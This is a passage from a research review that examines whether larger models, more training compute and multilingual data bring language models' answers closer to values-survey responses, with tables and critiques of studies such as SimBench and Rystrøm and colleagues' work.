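| Qwen2.5 | Base | 0.5B: −3.0; 1.5B: 5.3; 3B: 8.8; 7B: 8.8; 14B: 11.9; 32B: 12.3; 72B: 13.3 |
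| Llama 3.1 | Base | 8B: 4.1; 70B: 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 | Base | 1B: −16.2; 4B: −0.7; 12B: 7.7; 27B: 5.5 |
| OLMo 2 | Base | 7B: 2.6; 13B: 13.8; 32B: 15.9 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, which means that

score ≈ a + b × log₂(N),

where N is the number of parameters and b is the gain from each doubling. They note that this already implies diminishing returns, because each further point takes more additional parameters than the last. A stronger reading comes from Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, who also ran controlled experiments on training compute. They summarise SimBench as roughly log-linear in smaller models, with diminishing returns in larger ones. On their reading, the gain from each doubling itself shrinks.

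The scores in the table allow a check. Between two models of the same family,

gain per doubling = (S₂ − S₁) / log₂(N₂ / N₁),

where S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the smaller and the larger model. For post-trained Qwen2.5, this comes to about 15 points from 3B to 7B and 14 from 7B to 14B, but only 2.5 from 14B to 32B and 3.3 from 32B to 72B. Gemma 3 gained 13 points per doubling between 4B and 12B and nothing between 12B and 27B, the only step among post-trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that was not statistically significant. OLMo 2 also slowed, from about 35 points per doubling to 7.

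The figures for these three families support Ziems and colleagues. Llama 3.1, however, improved at a nearly constant rate, gaining 5.3 points per doubling from 8B to 70B and 4.7 from 70B to 405B. But with only three sizes and a wide gap between the first two, a steep rise followed by a slower one would look much the same. Even in Qwen2.5, the gain per doubling shrank only once, at around 14B. The slowdown can't be due to models approaching the maximum score, since the largest still score below 30.

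Much of the steep part of the curve seems to come from how small post-trained models answer. At 3B, the base version of Qwen2.5 scored 8.8 and the post-trained version −12.0. The 3B model had evidently learned something about people from its training text that did not show in its stated percentages. Between 3B and 14B, the post-trained models gained 33 points and the base models gained 3. Either post-training harmed the small models more, or small models were worse at putting an estimate into numbers. Failure to follow the format does not explain the low scores, because every model eventually produced a valid set of percentages.

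Size has a weaker effect in base models. Base Qwen2.5 gained only 1.4 points from 14B to 72B, while the post-trained versions gained 6.9. Base Llama 3.1 did worse at 70B than at 8B, but that drop may be an artefact of how the models were stored. To save memory, Hu and colleagues stored the 70B model's parameters in 4 bits each and the 8B model's in 8. The two models' average distances from the human answers differ by just 0.004. In a separate check on the post-trained Llama 8B, using 4 bits instead of 16 increased the distance by 0.010, so the coarser storage alone could account for the drop. Qwen was much less sensitive to coarser storage, so this does not explain base Qwen's small gain.

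### Comparisons across families

Sukiennik and colleagues found the best-known exception to the rule that larger models do better. Of the ten models they tested, the best was GLM-4, a 9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Only one of the ten was smaller. GLM-4 came first on both plain distance from the countries' true scores and the deviation ratio.

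Sukiennik and colleagues still describe the overall relationship between size and alignment as "somewhat log-linear". But four of the ten sizes are estimates, because OpenAI and Google have not published the figures: about 20B for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 200B for GPT-4o, 1,500B for Gemini 1.5 and 1,750B for GPT-4. The last two are the largest of the ten, so they strongly affect the slope of any fitted line. The sizes are also not fully comparable, because DeepSeek-V2.5 (236B) is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

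The questionnaire also makes individual ranks uncertain, because each cultural dimension is a weighted combination of differences between only four items. A country's score averages many people's answers, while a model's score comes from one number per item, averaged over three nearly identical runs, so changing a single answer by one step can shift its score on a whole dimension. GLM-4's result shows that a small model can do well on this test, but it is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

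Smaller models also outperformed some larger ones in the other studies. On SimBench, the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B scored 20.8 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 16.6, although larger models scored higher within both families. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B's default answers were closer to the survey answers from China and Germany than DeepSeek-V3's were, although DeepSeek-V3 has several hundred billion parameters. Post-training can matter as much as size. Two successive post-training versions of OLMo 2 13B scored −20.5 and 9.4 on SimBench, a slightly larger gap than the one between Llama 3.1 8B and 405B.

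A model's knowledge may predict its SimBench score better than its size does. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found that SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, but at only 0.48 with a test of competition mathematics. Larger models in a family usually have more knowledge, which would explain the trend within families. A small model trained on better text can also have more knowledge than an older, larger one, which would explain the exceptions. Eight models are too few to establish this, and the correlation does not show that knowledge causes the higher scores.

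The pattern across model families is no clearer among newer models. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real WVS respondents from 12 countries, including each person's age, religion and broad outlook, and asked how that person had answered one of six questions. The table shows how often seven post-trained models gave exactly the same answer as the person.

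| Model | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not published | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not published | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 70B | 50.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Not published | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not published | 43.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9B | 38.4% |

The three models with published sizes happen to fall in order of size, but less than a point separates Llama from Gemma, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 13 points wide. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the table, came first. It was also the only one to beat always giving the most common answer to each question, which was right 52.6% of the time. All the models scored well below the 63.2% they would have reached by choosing the most common answer in each country, though that rule has the advantage of using the same data it is tested on.

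The July 2026 study by Wedgwood and colleagues includes some of the newest models in this literature, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It provides little evidence about the effect of size, because its four models come from four developers and only Qwen3-235B has a published parameter count. It also does not update the SimBench results, where the top score of 40.8 dates from early 2025.

### Why the studies disagree

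One comparison within a model family found no clear benefit from size. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) tested models that take images as well as text. The researchers showed the models pictures of the same person in different settings, such as a church or a mosque, different countries, or a poorer or richer home, and asked what moral, ethical and political values the person held. Another language model sorted the answers into categories. The researchers then checked whether the settings ranked in the same order as the corresponding groups in the WVS and in a second survey, on moral attitudes.

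When the test was repeated with four sizes of InternVL3 (1B, 8B, 14B and 38B), agreement with the surveys showed no strong trend with size. In the WVS, people with lower incomes express more support for authority, on items such as confidence in the army and the police, but models of all four sizes wrongly associated authority more with people in richer settings. The 1B model reversed the survey's order completely.

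The models range from 1B to 38B parameters, which includes the sizes at which Qwen2.5 improved most, so the range of sizes cannot explain why this result differs from those for Qwen2.5. However, the task is quite different. Guessing a stranger's values from a picture is a form of stereotyping, and a model could know the survey results without applying them to such a guess. Post-training may also discourage such guesses; Gemma 4 31B refused to answer more than 90% of the time. The income test is also coarse. With three income levels, a single rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so a modest improvement might not be visible.

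The choice of measure is probably the main reason these results differ. Howard and colleagues score only the order of the groups, so a model doesn't score higher for matching how people in general respond. Matching people in general does raise scores on the measures that Kim and Baek, Liu and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues used. If this is mainly what improves with size, those scores should rise and the rank agreement should stay flat, which is what happened. The Qwen2.5 results from Liu and colleagues also support this explanation, since naming the country helped the largest model hardly more than the smallest. GPT-5 gained much more from a country name, which shows that some models do use such information, but GPT-5's size is unknown and it differs from Qwen2.5 in many other ways. Scoring models of different sizes from one text-only family on how well they match the differences between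 countries would test this explanation directly.

Even within one model family, size also helps more on some tasks than on others. Ziems and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B and Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B on records of psychology experiments, then had them predict participants' choices. Larger models did significantly better on two experiments where training compute had strongly affected results in earlier tests. On four of the five experiments where that effect had been weak or uncertain, size made no significant difference in either family. These experiments concern choices and learning, not values, but they show why a trend across a mixed collection such as SimBench may not hold for every part of it.

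### Longer reasoning at answer time

A developer can also spend more computation when the model answers, by having it write out a chain of reasoning first. This helps a great deal in mathematics and programming. Hu and colleagues tested it in four models and found no meaningful benefit on SimBench:

| Model | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Low to high reasoning effort | 27.8 | 29.0 |
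| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No reasoning to a budget of 4,000 tokens | 40.8 | 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer to step-by-step prompt | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct answer to step-by-step prompt | 32.9 | 33.2 |

They suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes the predicted answers too rational, whereas people often answer by habit or rule of thumb. A simpler explanation is that reasoning cannot supply missing facts, such as how many Nigerians trust their neighbours. The results from Liu and colleagues fit either explanation, since GPT-5 had the highest average agreement in their study with its reasoning effort set to low. SimBench tested models from early 2025 with modest amounts of reasoning, so its results leave open whether the much longer reasoning of later models would help.

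## Training compute and the amount of training data

The models in a family such as Llama 2 are all trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them shows the effect of extra parameters. A developer can also use compute to train on more text. In one controlled experiment, the error of base models on World Values Survey questions fell steadily as training compute grew. But the models trained with more compute had both more parameters and more training text, and there is almost no direct evidence on the effect of more text alone.

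### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. Researchers call this error the loss. In ordinary training, it is large when the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. The usual form of the law is

log L ≈ β log C + α,

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and α and β are constants that researchers estimate from a set of trained models. The slope β is negative. On a graph with logarithmic axes the formula gives a straight line, which means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^β. If β is −0.1, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 21%, and another ten times lowers what remains by 21% again. Each step therefore brings a smaller absolute gain, but the line never levels off.

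In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues made the best-known early estimates of how loss on general text falls as model size and training data grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports their exponents as 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for training tokens. With these exponents, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and doubling the training text lowers it by about 6%, as long as the other is not in short supply.

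A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Under the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute in FLOPs, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a budget of 10²⁰ FLOPs covers about 83 billion tokens for a model with 0.2 billion parameters, 17 billion for one with 1 billion, and 1.4 billion for one with 12 billion. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (2023) describes IsoFLOP analysis, the usual procedure for finding the best split. Researchers train models of several sizes at each compute budget, fit a curve to their losses, and take its lowest point as the compute-optimal model. They then fit the scaling law through the lowest points of all the budgets.

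Experiments of this kind changed how developers train models. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra compute to add parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same compute but only a quarter of the text (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow in proportion.

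### A controlled test on the World Values Survey

Ziems and colleagues applied this method to survey answers in July 2026. They used 85 models that Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) had trained for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. The models have between 0.2 and 12 billion parameters and were trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs of compute. They all use the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 and were trained on DCLM, a filtered collection of mostly English web pages. None had any post-training. The models therefore differ in little except their number of parameters and training tokens.

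The survey data came from wave 7. Ziems and colleagues grouped respondents by seven traits: country or territory, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. One group might be rural, working-class millennial women in Bangladesh who have a primary education and call religion very important. A question counted for a group only if at least 30 of its members had answered it. Few groups defined this narrowly are that large, so only 17 countries and territories remained. Most are in Asia or North Africa, and Canada is the only Western country. With 30 respondents, a share of one half has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the human answers are rather noisy.

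Each prompt looked like an interview in progress. It included the region and the group's answers to questions about the other six traits, then ended with a new question, such as how important family is. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each option and measured the error as the KL divergence between the survey answers and the model's distribution.

The error fell along a nearly straight line on the logarithmic scale, and compute explained 85% of its variance. Ziems and colleagues found this surprising, because such tasks depend partly on cultural context that web text covers poorly. The fit was even closer for choices in psychology experiments (97%) and for answers in the latest round of a long-running American panel study (88%). In six of the psychology experiments, however, there was no statistically significant improvement with compute.

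The 85% comes from small models trained over a narrow range of compute. The line runs through the compute-optimal model at each budget, so it rests on far fewer than 85 points, and the largest budget is only 100 times the smallest. The scaling experiments in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) went up to 10²² FLOPs, and the flagship model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 380,000 times the largest budget here. Qwen2.5's slowdown on SimBench above 14 billion parameters is well outside the tested range, so the experiment doesn't contradict it. The forecasts that Ziems and colleagues make for larger models assume that the line stays straight.

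The prompt format also affects how smooth such a trend looks. Held and colleagues tried several formats on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Scale explained 28% of the variance in loss when they used only the probability of each option's letter, and 61% when they used the letter together with the option's text. Ziems and colleagues adopted the second format, which is sensible because a bias toward certain letters can hide what a model has learned. However, a less favourable format might have given a much looser fit.

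A falling KL divergence can also have more than one cause. A weak model's divergence is largest on questions where people agree. Americans are divided on the importance of religion, so a uniform guess on that question has a divergence of only 0.02. On a question that splits people 90%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5%, the same guess has a divergence of 1.0. A model can therefore remove much of its average error by learning how people in general respond, and the overall fit doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this.

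The relationship is looser in less controlled comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 models from many families, with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, with people's choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The distance from the human choices fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in parameters, but size explained only half of the variance. The models span a much wider range of sizes than the suite from Held and colleagues, but they also differ in design, training text and post-training. A logarithmic curve explained almost as much of the variance as a power law (47% against 50%), so the shape of the trend is hard to determine even with this range.

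### Survey accuracy and general ability

The 85 models were too weak to show how more capable ones would perform, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. These came from families such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, and the ones they list date from 2024 or earlier. Compute doesn't put these models on a common scale because each family has its own training text and methods, so the researchers used general ability instead. They combined each model's scores on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, reasoning, programming and instruction following into a single factor, the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. This factor accounted for 62% of the variance in the scores.

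Models that scored higher on this factor generally had lower survey errors, but the strength of the relationship varied widely by country. The factor explained 60% of the variance in error for Canada and 6% for Pakistan.

For Canada, Ziems and colleagues also report which benchmarks correlated with accurate predictions. The table compares these results with the correlations Hu and colleagues found between SimBench scores and other benchmarks. Ziems and colleagues correlated benchmark scores with error, so the table reverses the sign of their figures to make a higher number mean a closer link with accuracy in both studies.

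| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd | Common sense in interpreting sentences | 0.78 | Ziems and colleagues, Canada |
| HellaSwag | Expectations about everyday events | 0.73 | Ziems and colleagues, Canada |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.47 | Ziems and colleagues, Canada |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 0.42 | Ziems and colleagues, Canada |
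| HumanEval | Programming | 0.38 | Ziems and colleagues, Canada |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 0.94 | Hu and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.86 | Hu and colleagues |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 0.79 | Hu and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between assistants | 0.71 | Hu and colleagues |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 | Hu and colleagues |

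In both studies, the links were weakest for technical skills such as programming and competition mathematics, and stronger for knowledge or common sense. This makes sense if predicting a survey mostly depends on knowing what people are like.

The correlation of 0.94 is higher than any Ziems and colleagues found, but it is based on only eight models, and the standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 0.99. The interval for competition mathematics is about −0.3 to 0.9. The two intervals overlap, so the order of the benchmarks is uncertain.

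The tasks also differ. In SimBench, assistants have to state percentages, which takes some skill at following instructions, whereas Ziems and colleagues read the probabilities directly from base models. SimBench also includes datasets in which people answered factual questions, such as general knowledge quizzes. A model that can answer these questions correctly has an advantage in predicting people's responses, which would strengthen the link with MMLU-Pro. Neither skill at following instructions nor the ability to answer factual questions gives a model these advantages on the WVS questions.

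### Assistants, default answers and other languages

The experiment with the 85 models gives good evidence that more compute lowers small base models' error on multiple-choice predictions about described groups. However, most people use assistants, which Ziems and colleagues left out because post-training tends to make answers less varied.

The effect of model size may depend on the task. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three pairs of base and post-trained models on 59 questions about economics from a Pew survey of Americans. In one task, the model repeatedly answered in its own words as a participant, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other, it directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. Two of the pairs are from the Olmo 3 family, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion,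 although the larger post-trained model belongs to a slightly later release. The table gives these two pairs' average total variation distance from the human answers, where lower is better and a uniform guess scores 0.271.

| Version | Task | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Answering as a participant | 0.248 | 0.274 |
| Base | Estimating percentages | 0.278 | 0.223 |
| Post-trained | Answering as a participant | 0.372 | 0.427 |
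| Post-trained | Estimating percentages | 0.285 | 0.185 |

The larger models were better at estimating percentages but no better at answering as a participant, and among the post-trained models, the larger ones were clearly worse at it. Two sizes and one survey topic are too few to establish a trend. But Ziems and colleagues used interview prompts that resemble answering as a participant, so it is uncertain whether the improvement they found would continue in base models of this size. It is safer to expect larger assistants to get better at stating percentages, which also fits the SimBench results.

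The experiment did not measure default answers, because every prompt described a group. The training corpus was mostly English and the example prompt is in English, so the slope could differ for a model trained on the same amount of text in many languages.

### The amount of text on its own

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that, for compute-optimal training, parameters and training text should grow in proportion. Under that rule, 100 times the compute means about ten times the parameters and ten times the text, so the fall in survey error could come mainly from the added parameters or mainly from the added text.

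Hoffmann and colleagues also used a formula that separates the two, which *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) gives as

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b.

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, the middle term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the loss from having too little text. Estimating the terms requires models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. The suite from Held and colleagues includes such models and is public, but Ziems and colleagues report survey errors only for the compute-optimal models.

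Held and colleagues separated the effects of parameters and training text on a related task, predicting written English from different parts of the world. When they gave a model of fixed size more text, its predictions improved for all regions, but the gaps relative to American English hardly changed. The gaps did change when they held the text fixed and added parameters. If survey answers behaved the same way, more web text of the same kind would improve predictions for every country without helping the worst-predicted ones catch up. But the fixed-size model had only 40 million parameters, and predicting how Nigerians write is a different task from predicting what they believe.

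Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Kim and Baek found that the base versions of Llama 3 correlated better with Asian countries' WVS answers than those of Llama 2 did. They attribute this to the languages in the training data rather than its volume, because over 5% of Llama 3's text was high-quality material in more than 30 languages other than English. Both the languages and the volume changed between the two models, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Phi-3 scored above Llama 3 8B in the same study after training on 3.3 trillion tokens, less than a quarter as many, so the amount of text does not by itself determine how well a model matches the survey.

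The content of the training text does seem to matter. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between the positions that training documents take on eight policy issues and the positions that the resulting models express. This finding concerns the balance of opinion in the text, so doubling a corpus without changing that balance might not change a model's answers at all.

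A cleaner test would follow one model through its training. Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. A later checkpoint has the same number of parameters as an earlier one but has been trained on more text. Researchers have compared models of different sizes within a family, as Liu and colleagues did with Qwen2.5, but no published study appears to have given values survey questions to a series of checkpoints, or to models of equal size trained on different amounts of the same text. *Value Drifts*, which traces how models' values change during post-training, notes that earlier work mostly examined fully trained models.

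The closest checkpoint studies look at moral concepts inside a model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B from the first 36,000 training steps. At each one, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell moral sentences from neutral ones using the model's internal numbers. The classifiers reached their best accuracy by step 3,000 for all six kinds of moral concern tested, including fairness, loyalty and authority, although each test had only 16 examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also covers 37 checkpoints of that model and similarly reports that the arrangement of these concepts forms early and later training refines it. A model thus needs little text to recognise that a sentence is about loyalty. Learning what share of Egyptians put loyalty first could take far more text, because that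 fact is much more specific.

Small models seem to gain only modestly on general benchmarks from extra training text. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a version of OLMo 2 1B trained on 210 billion tokens reached 94% of the benchmark score of the standard version, which was trained on 4 trillion, or 19 times as many. Repetition in the training text may be one reason. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 400 models and found that returns diminish faster when new text largely repeats earlier training text. If survey accuracy depends on general knowledge, it might level off similarly. However, a model can keep learning rare facts without much change in its average benchmark score, and the opinions of people in a small country are probably among the rarer facts on the web.

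The checkpoints needed for a direct test already exist. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, and of Apertus 8B, from 210 billion to 15 trillion. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints of OLMo 2, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and of the older Pythia family. With these, a researcher could vary model size and the amount of training text separately. Developers often change the mixture of text near the end of training, so the last checkpoints would need separate analysis. A rise in agreement with surveys at that stage could come from the new material instead of the larger total.

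## Multilingual training data and multilingual ability

Developers trained the first widely used language models mostly on English text, so an obvious way to improve agreement with survey answers from Egypt or Brazil is to add Arabic or Portuguese text to the training data. Some researchers have compared models trained on different amounts of non-English text. Others have tested a model's grammar, reading or knowledge in a language, or studied how it responds when the prompt is in that language.

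A model's training data in a language, its skill in that language, and the values it expresses when prompted in it are different things, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. A larger model can be better at Danish than a smaller one trained on the same amount of Danish text. A model can write fluent Arabic and still give answers typical of Western countries. If its answers change when the prompt is in Arabic, that does not show that training on more Arabic text would bring them closer to Egyptian survey responses.

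Training on multilingual text may well help models match values surveys, but no comparison so far isolates its effect. Greater skill in a language correlates with closer agreement with survey answers in only some model families. Prompting in the local language changes a model's answers considerably, but often doesn't move them toward the country's own survey answers.

### More text in other languages

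The main argument for multilingual text comes from Kim and Baek, who asked open models WVS questions in English and named a country in each prompt. Most models matched Western countries best, but the Yi models correlated significantly better with non-Western ones. Kim and Baek attribute this to the large Chinese corpus in Yi's training data. They draw the same conclusion from Llama 3, which matched Asian countries better than Llama 2 did. If they are right, models can use what they learn from Chinese text when they answer in English.

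Both comparisons have other explanations. Yi comes from a different developer than Llama 2, and it had more training text and different post-training. Chinese text should also help most with China, but Kim and Baek describe an advantage across non-Western countries. This broader advantage could come from transfer between languages, or Yi could be a better model overall. Llama 3's training data included more non-English text than Llama 2's, but also several times as much English text.

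The company Cohere built Aya-23 to work in 23 languages, including Chinese and German. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, its 35-billion-parameter version and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the two lowest average agreement scores of eight models. Aya-23's default answers in English scored 0.804 for China and 0.818 for Germany, while Llama 3 70B, which was trained mostly on English text, scored 0.824 and 0.844. Liu and colleagues suggest that Aya-23 belongs to an earlier generation and may cover less common languages poorly. It also has half as many parameters as Llama 3 70B. Multilingual training did not make up for these disadvantages, but it may still help.

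*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared multilingual models with models trained on one language, and found no convincing evidence that the multilingual ones captured moral differences between countries better. However, some of the models it tested are very old, such as GPT-2 Large from 2019. On sex before marriage, the variance between countries was 0.219 in the WVS but 0.008 in GPT-2 Large's answers. Models this weak may miss the differences between countries regardless of which languages they were trained on.

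Older studies use the amount of text online in place of the amount in the training data, which developers rarely disclose. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models 94 WVS questions for 21 country-language pairs. They counted an answer as an error if it differed from the survey average by at least half of that average. The share of websites in each language ranged from 49.7% for English to 0.0001% for Hausa and Shona. The logarithm of this share explained 72% of the variance in the pairs' error rates for GPT-4 Turbo and 44% for the newer GPT-4o.

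Kazemi and colleagues take the weaker link in GPT-4o as a sign that OpenAI had used more than text from the web. Performance in languages with few websites improved by 10 percentage points between the two models relative to languages with many, but part of this gain came from higher error rates in the languages with many websites, especially American English.

The definition of an error may exaggerate the link. A model's answer of 3 counts as an error when the survey average is 2, but an answer of 8 does not when the average is 6. On the WVS questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable, strict countries have averages near the bottom of the scale, so small differences count as errors there. Ethical values was one of three topics on which languages with few websites had clearly higher error rates. Kazemi and colleagues also left out Mandarin, which had an unusually high error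 rate for a language with 1.2% of websites. Because every prompt both named the country and used its language, a high error rate could come from poor knowledge of the country or poor skill in the language.

None of these researchers tested the effect of multilingual training data directly, by training otherwise identical models on different shares of multilingual text and giving them the same survey.

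### Skill in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese

Rystrøm and colleagues made the most careful study of multilingual ability. They chose Danish and Dutch because most speakers of each live in one country, and English and Portuguese because their speakers live in several. Danish and Dutch make up a small part of training data, and most post-training is in English. Prompts in Danish should produce Danish values if a model's values come from its pretraining text, and American values if they come from post-training.

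Rystrøm and colleagues compared nine models from three families. Google's Gemma 2 models have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the OLMo 2 models from the research institute Ai2 have 7 to 32 billion. The OpenAI models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, successive products that differ in much more than size. The researchers also tried Llama and Mistral models, but these often did not follow the instructions or replied in English regardless of the prompt's language.

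In the preprint by Rystrøm and colleagues, each prompt described a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic and asked for a summary of the interviews. The prompt named no country, so only its language hinted at who the citizens were. The team drew 300 prompts from the 1,750 possible combinations of 35 topics, five wordings of each topic and ten versions of the instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated these prompts, and the team checked the translations. Another model then labelled each imagined citizen as for, against or neither. After the team discarded replies in the wrong format or language, between 111 and 299 remained for each combination of model and language.

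Agreement is the correlation, across topics, between the imagined and the real shares in favour. To relate it to language skill, Rystrøm and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression, which allows for the fact that many of the observations come from the same model:

agreement = a(model) + c(language) × self-consistency + b(family, language) × skill + error.

Here a is a separate starting level for each model, c is the effect of giving steadier answers, and b, the slope of interest, is how much agreement rises with skill in a given family and language. Skill is the model's average score on three or four tests in the language. If skill runs from 0 to 1, a slope of 0.44 means that a gain of 10 percentage points on the tests goes with a 0.044 higher correlation.

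The self-consistency term keeps steadier answers from being mistaken for better knowledge of a culture, but it can also hide part of the real benefit of language skill. If greater skill in Danish makes a model's answers steadier, and steadier answers match Danes' survey answers better, then that part of the benefit is counted in c instead of b.

In the published version, the slope relating language ability to survey agreement was positive and statistically significant for Gemma in all four languages. For OLMo it was 0.44 in Danish and 0.29 in Dutch, both significant, but close to zero in English and Portuguese. For the OpenAI models it was not significantly different from zero in Danish and Dutch, and significantly negative in English and Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that better language skills do not guarantee better agreement. Self-consistency had a clear positive effect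 in every language, with coefficients from 0.405 to 0.723.

Each slope rests on only three models. The preprint lists the test scores for Gemma and OpenAI, and their simple averages show how unevenly the models are spread:

| Language | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 30% | 61% | 66% | 67% | 74% | 74% |
| Dutch | 40% | 59% | 65% | 60% | 72% | 71% |
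| English | 37% | 62% | 69% | 60% | 88% | 88% |
| Portuguese | 37% | 53% | 64% | 72% | 83% | 87% |

Most of Gemma's range in Danish, Dutch and English lies between the 2B and 9B models, so its slope mainly reflects the 2B model's poor performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have almost the same scores in those three languages, so the OpenAI slope there is effectively a comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its two successors. In Danish, the gap in skill between GPT-3.5 Turbo and those successors is only about 7 points.

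The tests also measure more than language. The English tests cover academic knowledge, reading, school mathematics and programming, while the Danish tests include idioms and judging whether sentences are grammatical. English "skill" is therefore close to general ability, and within Gemma and OLMo it is also hard to separate from model size.

### How the results changed between versions

The preprint and the published paper have the same design and overall conclusion, but many individual results differ. The table gives the slopes for the OpenAI models and, for each slope, the probability of getting one at least that far from zero by chance.

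| Language | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 0.009 (p = 0.89) | 0.053 (p = 0.52) |
| Dutch | −0.19 (p = 0.004) | 0.049 (p = 0.59) |
| English | 0.11 (p = 0.04) | −0.24 (p = 0.009) |
| Portuguese | 0.089 (p = 0.10) | −0.30 (p < 0.001) |

Three of the four slopes changed sign. The English slope was statistically significant both times, but the first result was evidence that skill helps and the second was evidence that it hurts.

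The results on American bias changed even more. Rystrøm and colleagues call a model US-centred in a language if its answers match those of the United States better than those of the countries where people natively speak that language. For English, these include countries such as Britain and Kenya.

| Language | US-centred models, preprint | US-centred models, published version |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
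| Dutch | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| English | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

Between the versions, GPT-4.1 mini replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo as the model that labels the imagined citizens, and it was given an example statement for and against each topic. The researchers also revised how they convert survey answers into shares in favour, corrected self-consistency for labelling errors, allowed its effect to differ by language, and added the OLMo models. The highest agreement scores rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7. Both versions report the same range of valid replies, 111 to 299, which suggests that the Gemma and OpenAI models' replies were largely the same and that the scores rose because of the changes in processing.

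It isn't possible to tell which change mattered most, but the new labelling model is a plausible candidate. A labelling model that consistently mislabels Portuguese text would affect every model's Portuguese score, and the Portuguese result did flip for every model. The new labels are probably better, since they matched human labels on 91% of 200 statements, but agreement could still differ between languages.

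The low p-values did not make the result reliable because they account only for random variation between replies, not for the choice of labelling model or the coding of the survey questions. Such choices can move a slope from 0.11 to −0.24, so an effect of that size in one language and one model family is weak evidence, even if it is statistically significant. The same caution applies to OLMo's slopes, which appear only in the published version.

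The explanation changed along with the results between the preprint and the published paper. The published paper suggests that models show less American bias in languages spoken mainly in one country because the text in those languages is culturally more uniform. Its results for Danish and Dutch fit this explanation. In the preprint, Dutch was among the most US-centred languages and Portuguese the least, so the same explanation would not have fit. The study was designed to test whether models' values come from training text or from post-training, and the two versions support opposite answers for Dutch.

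In both versions, Gemma's slopes are positive in every language, all the models are US-centred in English, and more consistent answers go with higher agreement. The relationship between skill and agreement also differs across model families in both.

### A capability threshold

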